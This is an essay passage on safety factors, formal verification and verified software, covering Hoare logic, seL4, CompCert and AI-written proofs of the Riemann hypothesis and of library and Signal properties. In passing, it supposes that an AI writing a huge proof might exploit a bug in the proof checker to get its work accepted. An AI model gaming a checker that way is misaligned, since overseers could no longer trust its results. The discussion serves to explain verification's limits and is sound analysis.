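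In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) argues that engineers also use safe design to cope with hazards that have no meaningful probability. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and evaluating the effect of safety measures. But they argue that in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure, and that engineers still need safety factors for the dangers it leaves out.

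Engineering practice has moved towards a mixture of calculation and judgement. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed combining an allowable risk with an "uncertainty factor", which leaves room for judgement where information is incomplete. Europe's structural codes now use separate factors linked to a target reliability, typically 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones. If 15 kN of the rod's load is permanent and 25 kN is variable, the designer checks the rod against 1.35 × 15 + 1.5 × 25, or about 58 kN. According to *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014), the probabilistic approach should in principle handle all the uncertainties, but engineers still add quality assurance and robust design. Robust design means arranging a structure so that local damage doesn't bring down the whole. For example, adding a second rod would help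 even if the first broke for an unknown reason.

### Building the conditions for a law

In *The Dappled World* (1999), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright offers an explanation of how engineers get such regular behaviour from materials that can always surprise them. She argues that exact laws of nature describe what happens inside special arrangements, which she calls nomological machines (from the Greek *nomos*, law). Such a machine has components with stable capacities, fixed in place and shielded from outside interference. When it runs repeatedly, it produces the regular behaviour that scientists write down as a law. The solar system is a rare natural example, since little disturbs the planets. Cartwright contrasts such cases with the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blowing about a city square, where mechanics gives no usable prediction of where the note will land.

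Many physicists would reply that the banknote obeys the same laws as the planets and that its path is just too hard to calculate. An engineer who wants the note to land in a particular place doesn't have to settle this, because putting it in a weighted envelope and dropping it down a tube works either way.

Digital electronics relies heavily on this idea. In a once common family of logic chips, a chip sending a 1 puts out at least 2.4 volts, and a chip receiving anything above 2.0 volts treats it as a 1. For a 0, the sender puts out at most 0.4 volts and the receiver accepts anything below 0.8. Electrical noise of up to 0.4 volts therefore doesn't change the value received. The 1s and 0s are exact even though the voltages never are, provided that the power supply stays close to 5 volts and the chip stays between 0 and 70 degrees Celsius. The voltage margin is a safety factor, but each chip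 also restores the signal, so small errors don't build up along the chain. The argument that programming is an exact science depends on engineers having done this work in the hardware.

Despite Aristotle's point about matter, engineers can get behaviour with almost no exceptions by building the conditions under which a rule holds and applying the rule inside them. But somebody has to maintain those conditions. If a fan clogs with dust and the chip passes 70 degrees, the rule about voltages no longer applies. An engineer can add a temperature sensor that shuts the machine down, but the sensor also needs the right conditions to work. Cartwright's definition allows for this by requiring only an arrangement that is fixed "enough" and an environment that is stable "enough", and deciding what is enough requires judgement. Users can also remove the shielding on purpose, as the Codex users who switched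 off the sandbox did.

### What lasting bridges show

Critics of provable safety expect, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world. One critic, Andrew Dickson, added in 2024 that even these would hold only over short periods. Steve Omohundro, co-author of *Provably Safe Systems*, replied with the example of bridges. The world has about 5 million of them, many have stood for centuries, and failures are rare enough to make the news. Engineers build them using precise rules, equations and tables of material properties, and they know where their models apply. Omohundro proposed writing those rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. That a design follows the rules would then be a theorem, and anyone could check its proof without trusting the designer.

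The example answers part of Dickson's claim. Reliable behaviour over a century is much more than a rough approximation over a short period, and engineers achieved it with written rules and without a complete physics of bridges. Omohundro is also right that a checkable proof reduces the need to trust the person who supplies it. A town could confirm that a bridge design follows the code even if it suspected the designer was careless or corrupt.

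However, the proof would show only that the design follows the rules. The evidence that such bridges stand up comes from the record of past bridges, which also reflects inspection, repair and designers who wanted their bridges to stand. Old bridges still in use are also a biased sample, because they exclude the ones that collapsed. The rules of the late 1930s treated wind as a steady push, so a formal version of them could have correctly certified that the Tacoma Narrows design followed the rules, and the bridge would still have collapsed.

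Another participant in the exchange raised an objection that matters more for AI. He said he could build a bridge that collapses while following every current design principle, by looking for the places where the principles fail. Rules that work well for honest engineers may give little protection against a designer that searches for their gaps. Omohundro largely agreed. He explained that he meant the bridge example to answer only the remark about rough approximations, and that powerful adversaries call for a higher standard than current practice, with proofs covering every attack open to a specified class of adversary. The 5 million bridges are not evidence that engineers can meet that standard, since almost none of them had a designer looking for gaps in the rules.

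Omohundro also discussed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers, killing six people. He suggested extending proofs to the history and maintenance of the ship's parts. He granted that nobody can prevent physical failures altogether, so the aim would be to bound their probability and limit the damage. That is sensible, but it raises the same problem as the rod, where the bound depended on a number that nobody had measured.

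### Alchemy and the mechanics of learning

Bridge designers have rules worth formalising, but whether AI developers do has been disputed since December 2017. That month, Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award talk at the field's main conference, then called NIPS, that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists, he noted, had made real advances in metallurgy and glass, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He said researchers were training networks by methods that worked for reasons nobody understood. Rahimi thought that was tolerable for photo-sharing apps but not for systems used in health care.

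Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day (Synced, 2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight. He also thought that demanding theory had done harm. Although neural networks worked well in practice, researchers dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, because their training was not guaranteed to converge.

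LeCun's history is a good defence of inventing things before understanding them, but it doesn't address the worry about health care. Steam engines worked before thermodynamics, but their boilers exploded, and theory alone didn't fix that. Thermodynamics was half a century old in 1905, when a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state responded with detailed boiler rules, and American mechanical engineers published a national code a few years later. Much of the improvement in safety came from codified rules and inspection, which drew on theory and a long record of accidents.

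By 2026 researchers still disagreed about how much had changed. Nguyen (2026), of Google DeepMind, uses Rahimi's word in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that modern AI has advanced largely through "alchemical" experimentation. Researchers can predict some things, for instance that more computing power tends to improve performance and that a model retrained on new data forgets some of the old. But these predictions usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the law of gravity applies both to objects on the ground and to the Moon's orbit.

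Nguyen also observes that a neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so theorists don't face the usual gap between a model and the material thing it describes. Aristotle attributed the failure of exact rules to matter, but that explanation hardly applies here. Networks are hard to predict because their mathematics is too complicated, with up to trillions of parameters and messy data. Shielding a network from interference therefore won't make it predictable. Someone can run the same network on the same input a thousand times, get the same output each time, and still have no idea what it will do with a new input.

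*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), makes a more hopeful case. They accept that developers still find most training methods by trial and error, but they think a "learning mechanics" is emerging, comparable to the branches of mechanics in physics. One of their examples concerns gradient descent, the standard way of training a network by repeated small steps that reduce its error. Let η be the size of the steps and λ the sharpest curvature of the error surface at the current point. On a simple bowl-shaped surface, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, that multiplier is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays near that value. With η = 0.02, a researcher can predict a value of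 about 100 before training starts. The paper also describes work from 2025 by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues that closely models the whole path of such training.

Scaling laws are more useful to developers and less well understood. A network's error falls as a power of the computing used to train it. If the exponent is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing cuts the error by 11 percent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. But Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks from the data and the network's design. Developers have to measure them, much as engineers had to learn how large a safety factor should be by seeing which structures stood and which fell.

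Proponents of learning mechanics hope that a mature theory will provide rigorous foundations for AI safety work. Such a theory would help, but it does not aim to provide exact guarantees. It describes aggregate quantities, such as the average error over many examples, and its proponents deliberately prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. A developer could predict a coding agent's average error to three decimal places and still not know whether some instruction would make it delete a user's home directory.

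## What a proof about a program establishes

An ordinary program is usually easier to reason about than a trained network because programmers build it from steps that each have a stated effect. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Tony Hoare called programming "an exact science", meaning that one can in principle deduce from a program's text alone everything that will happen when it runs in a given environment.

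*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the idea to a paper Alan Turing wrote in 1949. Hoare contributed a set of axioms modelled on Euclid's. In his *Retrospective* (2009), he recalls wanting axioms strong enough for programmers to show that their programs were correct, yet weak enough to suit the very different machines of the time.

### Proving three lines correct

A claim in Hoare's system is called a "Hoare triple", which modern textbooks write as {before} program {after}. It means that if the "before" condition is true when the program starts, and the program finishes, then the "after" condition is true at the end.

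This program swaps two numbers without using any extra storage:

```
x := x + y
y := x − y
x := x − y
```

The sign := means "work out the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left". If x starts as 7 and y as 5, then x becomes 12, y becomes 7, and x becomes 5. The claim to prove covers any two whole numbers a and b:

> {x = a and y = b} program {x = b and y = a}

The proof mainly uses Hoare's axiom for assignment. For a condition to be true of x after the line x := e, the same condition must be true of e before it. For example, x > 10 holds after x := x + 1 only if x + 1 > 10 held before. The prover can therefore start from the goal and work backwards, replacing x with e at each assignment.

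1. The goal, after the last line, is x = b and y = a.
2. The last line stores x − y in x. Writing x − y in place of x shows what must hold before that line: x − y = b and y = a.
3. The middle line stores x − y in y. Writing x − y in place of y gives x − (x − y) = b and x − y = a. Since x − (x − y) is just y, this simplifies to y = b and x − y = a.
4. The first line stores x + y in x. Writing x + y in place of x gives y = b and (x + y) − y = a, which simplifies to y = b and x = a.

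That is the starting condition. Two of Hoare's rules then complete the proof. One joins consecutive lines when the condition after the first line is the condition needed before the second. The other lets the prover replace a condition with an equivalent one, as the algebra did here.

The proof covers every pair of numbers. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers would mean running about 18 billion billion cases, which would take 585 years at a billion a second. Programs with loops are harder to prove correct, because the prover has to find a condition that stays true after each pass through the loop. A Hoare triple also only describes what holds if the program finishes, so someone has to prove separately that it does.

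The simplifications in the swap proof are facts about the whole numbers of mathematics, but a computer can store numbers only up to some maximum. Hoare allowed for this by offering a choice of axioms for what happens when a program adds 1 to the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 100, x starts as 70 and y as 50, so that the first line tries to store 120:

| What the machine does above 100 | Result of the swap | Is the triple true? |
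|---|---|---|
| Stops with an error | The program never finishes | Yes, but it is no help |
| Stays at 100 | x = 50, y = 50 | No, the 70 is lost |
| Starts again from 0 | x = 50, y = 70 | Yes |

The program's text is the same on all three machines, so Hoare's opening claim is true only if the "given environment" comes with a description of the machine's arithmetic. The assignment axiom also assumes that x and y name different places in memory. If a sorting program uses these three lines to swap an item with itself, it sets the item to 0.

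### Dijkstra's case for mathematics

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued for treating programming as mathematics in a 1988 essay, *On the Cruelty of Really Teaching Computing Science*. He said software differs from earlier engineering materials because it isn't continuous. A slightly thinner rod is slightly weaker, but changing one bit of a program can change its behaviour completely. Engineers therefore can't test a few cases and assume that cases in between will behave similarly, and they can't add a safety margin as they would by making a rod thicker. Dijkstra thought programmers should treat a program as a formula and develop it together with its proof. He proposed a first-year course in a programming language that no computer on campus could run, so that students wouldn't be tempted to test their work.

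Dijkstra described a program's specification as a firewall between two problems. The "correctness problem" is how to build something that meets the specification, and he wanted to use mathematics to solve it. The "pleasantness problem" is whether anyone would like what the specification describes, which he did not think mathematics could settle.

Discontinuity is a good reason to distrust testing, but it also makes proofs harder to maintain, because a small change to a program can invalidate its proof. Nine years earlier, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, had listed discontinuity among its reasons against verification, along with constant change and the complexity of specifications.

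### Proofs that nobody reads

Their main objection, though, was about why anyone believes a proof:

1. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem when colleagues read its proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in other work. Errors tend to come out along the way.
2. Nobody will do this for the proof of a program, which is long, dull and about a single program that will soon change.
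3. Proofs of programs therefore can't earn the confidence that mathematical proofs earn.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote in the 1977 version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification, as many computer scientists understood it, was "bound to fail in its primary purpose". The 1979 abstract makes the milder prediction that proofs will not play the same key role in software as in mathematics. Dijkstra compared the paper to a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. In a letter that the journal printed in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a general election can't decide whether a theorem is correct. Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach?* that, four decades later, the editor of a collection of classic papers told him a colleague still thought the paper went too far.

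Lamport is right that whether a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. But people who can't see directly whether it follows still need a reason to believe that it does, and the paper is about that reason.

The history of mathematics gives the first premise mixed support. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them, Percy Heawood, found the mistake. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer to check far more cases than anyone could check by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and check it themselves. He thought the computer's part of the proof was closer to an experiment. The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability depends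 on the reader and comes in degrees. He argued that a proof is still a proof when a student can't survey it, and saw no reason to reject one because professors can't either.

The more practical reply to De Millo and his co-authors is to have software check proofs instead of people. Human proofs need many readers because readers skip steps, get tired and trust famous authors. In the 1970s Robin Milner and his colleagues designed LCF, a system in which complicated software could search for a proof but only a small core, now usually called a kernel, could create theorems. If the searching software has a bug, it may fail to find a proof, but a correct kernel won't accept a false one. Only the kernel has to be right, and people have good reason to read it carefully because every proof in the system depends on it.

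This replaces scrutiny of each proof with scrutiny of a shared tool. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proving and programming are unavoidably social, but see no conflict with formal verification. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), his history of these disputes, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describes a disagreement among the builders of proof systems. Some insisted on a very small core, while others accepted larger, more complicated ones that could prove more by themselves, and no kernel could settle the disagreement.

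### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The objection was severely tested in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs at which the function equals zero. These zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed. Some are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2.

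Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Lean is the proof language that Omohundro wanted for bridges. A full-time reader going through one line a minute would need about 140 years to finish. The next day, two organisations announced that they had full confidence in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They were the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's shared library of mathematics.

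A kernel can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement written in the file, which may not be the statement people care about. In *MENTA v6*, González (May 2025) told a Lean forum that he had formalised a condition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, with no gaps in the proof. Five minutes later, another user pointed out that a comment in the code labelled the zeta function a stub, or placeholder. Lean could not detect this problem because the placeholder is a valid function.

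Alpöge avoided this problem by proving a statement that other people had written. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe developing the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib and stating the Riemann hypothesis there, well before anyone had a proof. The statement takes only a few lines and relies on definitions that mathematicians had already used to prove known theorems. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

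A false result could also get in through the assumptions, since Lean lets an author declare anything as an axiom. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice. A later extension by the organisation Axiom Math is less secure. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, it adds three outside results as axioms, which someone still has to check against the published theorems they are supposed to represent.

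The kernel itself could still be faulty. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean has had bugs. An AI system that writes 17 million lines while trying to get them accepted might find such a bug, even by accident. The checkers therefore exported the proof to a plain file that couldn't run code, and gave the file to several kernels written in different programming languages. The article argues that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

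Proof-checking kernels written by different people can share errors, because programmers working separately make some of the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of a program that different people had written to one specification. Several versions failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Suppose two kernels each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly accepting a particular proof. If those chances are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1 in a million, but if both programmers misread the same rule, the second kernel provides almost no extra protection.

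Mint reports that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. This makes an error considerably less likely, although those proofs also assume a consistent logic and a computer that runs the checker correctly. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that Alpöge could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. This is slightly too strong, because there could also be errors in the logic they share or the definitions behind the statement, but it's hard to point to a likely source of error.

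The proof has also become much shorter. On 23 November Alpöge said that his claim to have a 250,000-page written version was a joke, and admitted that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles" (quoted in Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*). Two days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version of about 76,000 lines, also written by Claude, and a more readable one of about 300,000. At a line a minute, a full-time reader would need about eight months for the short version, which supports Teller's view that surveyability is a matter of degree. But Sernau stressed that no mathematician had yet read it in full, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

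By early December, nobody had documented a serious error in the proof or completed an independent human review of it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had written a 265-page explanation with help from several AI models, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that it still lacked readable proofs of some intermediate results. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it drew up those rules "in a pre-AI era", and the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

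Mathematicians who accept the result do so largely for social reasons. TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports that dozens of people built the library independently and got the same proof file. Others had spent years writing kernels and arguing about definitions. De Millo and colleagues were therefore right that a proof needs a community before people believe it, but wrong that the community must work through the argument itself. Here the community examined the statement, the axioms and the checkers, which convinced many people within a day.

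James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng comparing the achievement to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering. Her complaint is a serious one about mathematics, but it matters less for a safety guarantee, because someone who relies on a guarantee mainly needs it to be true.

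The episode also weakens the argument that programs change too often for anyone to keep their proofs up to date. An AI model rewrote almost the whole proof in days, and the kernels could check the new version without anyone rereading it. But the theorem stayed the same, whereas people who change a program often want it to do something different.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest for specifications. The Riemann hypothesis is short, and mathematicians have cared about its exact meaning for 167 years. A specification for the coding agent's folder would be longer, and perhaps only a few employees would ever read it. They would have to remember, for instance, that a file inside the folder can be a link to one outside, so writing to it may change the outside file. If the specification didn't account for links, a kernel would accept a proof from it just as readily.

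### From the program to the machine

A theorem about the zeta function doesn't have to run anywhere, but a program does. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer built an objection on this difference in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Deduction can establish facts about abstract things, such as algorithms, because people fix their properties by definition.
2. A running program is a physical process in a machine, and people learn how physical things behave only from experience.
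3. Therefore no proof can establish how a running program will behave.

Ten computer scientists signed a letter attacking the journal for publishing the article. Hoare had already granted much of the article's point in 1969, which makes their anger easier to understand. He wrote that even with proofs that the program, its compiler (which translates it for the machine) and the hardware design were correct, the reliability of the electronics would still limit confidence in the results.

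The logician Jon Barwise gave a calmer reply in 1989. He compared program verification to applied mathematics in general, where a proof concerns a mathematical model of something and is useful to the extent that the model fits. An astronomer can deduce the date of an eclipse from a model of the solar system, and the deduction is useful even though the Moon is a physical object. Similarly, a verified program will behave as its specification requires if the machine behaves as modeled. Fetzer's conclusion is therefore too strong, because his premises show only that a proof can't establish how a program will behave on a machine without evidence about that machine.

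Intel's Pentium chip shows how that condition can fail. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician adding up reciprocals of primes, found that his new computer was dividing incorrectly. The chip computed 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because some entries were missing from a table in its circuits. A correctness proof for Nicely's program would have relied on the assumption that the chip divided correctly, so it wouldn't have covered his computer. Chip makers have since used formal verification widely on arithmetic circuits. This replaces that assumption with a smaller one, that the silicon matches the verified design, which still needs empirical support from manufacturing tests.

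### From the model to the world

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, had raised a broader problem in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He began with an incident in October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up the rising Moon, and the program's designers hadn't allowed for radar echoes from it. The computers had not broken down, and their program could have met its specification.

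Smith starts from the fact that people write both programs and specifications in terms of some model, such as a sky that contains aircraft and missiles. A correctness proof shows that the program and the specification agree. But every model leaves things out, and a computer connected to radars or weapons acts in a world that includes those things. The proof does not address how the model relates to that world. Smith therefore thought "correct" was a misleading word for programs that pass, since the proof shows only that two descriptions are consistent with each other.

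Barwise's answer to Fetzer can be extended to cover this by adding the condition "if the model of the surroundings is accurate", but that condition is harder to check. A chip maker can test a circuit against its design, which lists what the circuit should do, but there is no similar list of everything that might reflect a radar signal. The people at Thule did not account for the Moon until it rose and reflected theirs. Engineers who attach a world model to an AI system also have no complete list to check it against.

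Defenders of verification usually reply that they claimed only conditional certainty, and Dijkstra's firewall and Hoare's remark about electronics support them. On this reading, Fetzer and Smith correctly describe the limits of a proof but give no reason to stop proving programs correct. Someone who has proved the swap correct no longer has to worry about the algebra and can spend the time finding out what the machine does with values above its maximum.

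However, customers don't always hear about the conditions on which a proof depends. MacKenzie describes the case of VIPER, a microprocessor that scientists at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed in the 1980s for uses where failure could kill people. Its promoters advertised it as having a mathematical proof of correctness. Avra Cohn, a Cambridge researcher who did much of the proof work, had verified parts of the design, and she warned in print that a proof can only relate one description of a chip to another. Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to the technology, sued the ministry in 1991, arguing among other things that the claims about proof had misled it. The company went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what "proof" meant in those claims.

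## How formally verified software has fared

Fetzer argued that a proof can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave, but that leaves open how often verified programs fail in practice, and why. No court ruled on VIPER, but researchers have since tested and attacked enough verified software to give a partial answer. When a verified program fails, its specification may be wrong or incomplete. The fault may also lie in the trusted base, such as the hardware or unproved code that the program depends on. If the fault is in the proved core, which is the code that the proof covers, then the checker has accepted a false proof.

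### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each of them can reach. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues report proving that about 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification allows. The proof ran to around 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. The proof and the tools for it took about 20 person-years, whereas designing and writing the kernel took about two.

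Testing and ordinary use exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began. Verification exposed another 144, which helps justify its expense.

Klein and colleagues stated that their proof assumed the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel were correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Sewell, Myreen and Klein later removed most of the need to trust the compiler by checking the compiled kernel against its C source.

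The hardware was more difficult, because programs that share a processor can communicate through its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data, even if the kernel forbids them to communicate. One program sends a 1 by filling the cache with its own data, or a 0 by leaving the cache alone. The other program times its own memory reads, which take longer if the first program has pushed its data out. The kernel has passed no message between them, and its specification doesn't cover how long a read takes.

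David Cock and colleagues measured timing leaks on seL4 in *The Last Mile* (2014), using about 2,000 hours of observations. Defences that had been very effective a few processor generations earlier worked less well on newer chips. The leaks did not invalidate the proof, but someone relying on seL4 to protect secrets could still have had them exposed.

### A compiler under random tests

CompCert is a C compiler that Leroy and his colleagues verified in Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. CompCert's theorem is roughly that the compiled code behaves only in ways the C program allows.

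Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers for *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tried silently mistranslated some valid programs.

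CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, the part that reads the C program, which had only partly been proved correct. Csmith also exposed an error in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction has room only for numbers up to 32,768. The description omitted this limit because its writers expected a later tool, the assembler, to catch such numbers. The assembler did, so the user got an error message rather than a faulty program.

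After its front-end bugs were fixed, CompCert was the only tested compiler in which Csmith could find no mistranslations, despite about six years of processor time. Random tests can't rule out mistranslations, and Csmith's programs omitted some features of C, including floating-point numbers. But the same tests had found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler, so the proof seems to have made a large difference.

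### Bugs around the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects each system to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

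Many of the bugs were serious, and some crashed servers or made them return wrong results. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed the network would never deliver the same message twice, but its connecting code sent messages by a method that allows duplicates. One of the bugs in the verification tools could make IronFleet's build system report success when the prover had crashed.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more recent case, involving a verified version of the compression library zlib. The author fuzzed the program, running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to try to make it fail, and found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The overflow was in the Lean runtime, supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

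| Software | Specification | Trusted base | Proved core |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (timing study) | Doesn't mention time | Shared caches leak information | None found |
| CompCert (Csmith tests) | None found | Front end; description of the PowerPC | No mistranslation found |
| Three distributed systems | 3 bugs | 11 in connecting code, 2 in tools | None found |
| zlib in Lean | None reported | Overflow in the Lean runtime | None reported |

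The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. A correct proof rules out faults in the code it covers, so any failure must come from outside that code. The comparison with other compilers is better evidence because it shows that CompCert had fewer faults overall.

Proof checkers can also have bugs, and a single bug can affect many programs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that, in the summer of 2026, briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

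### Fuzz tests as theorems

Verification on the scale of seL4 was too expensive for most software, but AI models have lowered the cost. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person used AI to build and verify a whole system, from an application down to a chip design, in five weeks. That person was a formal methods specialist, and the paper doesn't claim that others could do the same.

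Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a broader test, conducted with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. Each test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to part of a library, such as an image decoder. The fuzzer tries one string after another and checks for crashes. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points.

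The proofs extend the no-crash claim from the strings that were tested to every string under 64 MB, a set so large that writing down its size would take more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines the property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code).

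Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. That averages roughly 750,000 lines per entry point, but Rocq checked them, so nobody had to read them. The proofs cover the machine instructions, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

Trying to prove that a program never crashes also exposes the cases in which it does. RBC-Ukraine reports that the project found hundreds of hidden errors, some of which ordinary testing had missed for years. In one decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another error was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, and only when the program had more than 2 GB of memory available. If the specification had covered only inputs up to 32 MB, the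 proof could have succeeded with that error still in place. Claude repaired errors it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs.

The guarantee is narrow, as Anthropic acknowledges. A decompressor that quietly returned the wrong file would satisfy the property, because it wouldn't crash. The programs are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time) and statically linked (all library code is inside the program file). They run in a modelled version of Linux on RISC-V processors. Most phones and servers use Arm or x86 chips, which need different machine instructions, so a proof about the RISC-V version doesn't directly cover the copy of the library that most people use. The proof still makes that copy more trustworthy, since both come from the same source code.

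### The Signal protocol

A month later, Google DeepMind reported more ambitious proofs. Its researchers and AI agents used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify parts of libsignal, as compiled for Arm processors under Linux. Libsignal is the library that implements the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages.

The proofs establish much more than the absence of crashes. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proved properties include confidentiality, authentication and some protection after an attacker has obtained a user's keys. For example, a key stolen today shouldn't unlock yesterday's messages. The proofs cover both how two people first agree on a secret key and how their keys keep changing as they talk.

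DeepMind researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then wrote the proofs. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that this took four weeks and that agents also audited the work, marking about 1 percent of it for people to look at again. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* notes that earlier verification by the Signal Foundation made the analysis faster. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes some earlier proofs, which cover the core of Signal's newer code for resisting quantum computers and are rerun whenever Signal's engineers change that code.

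Lean checked about 6.5 million lines of proof, but those proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the machine works, which people have to trust. At a line a minute, one person working full-time would need about 11 weeks to read them, which is possible for a small team.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* goes well beyond the proofs it reports when it concludes that "Signal is safe". The proofs assume that the basic cryptographic components work as described, and they don't cover the whole app or the phone it runs on. Someone who has taken over a phone can read messages off the screen without attacking the protocol.

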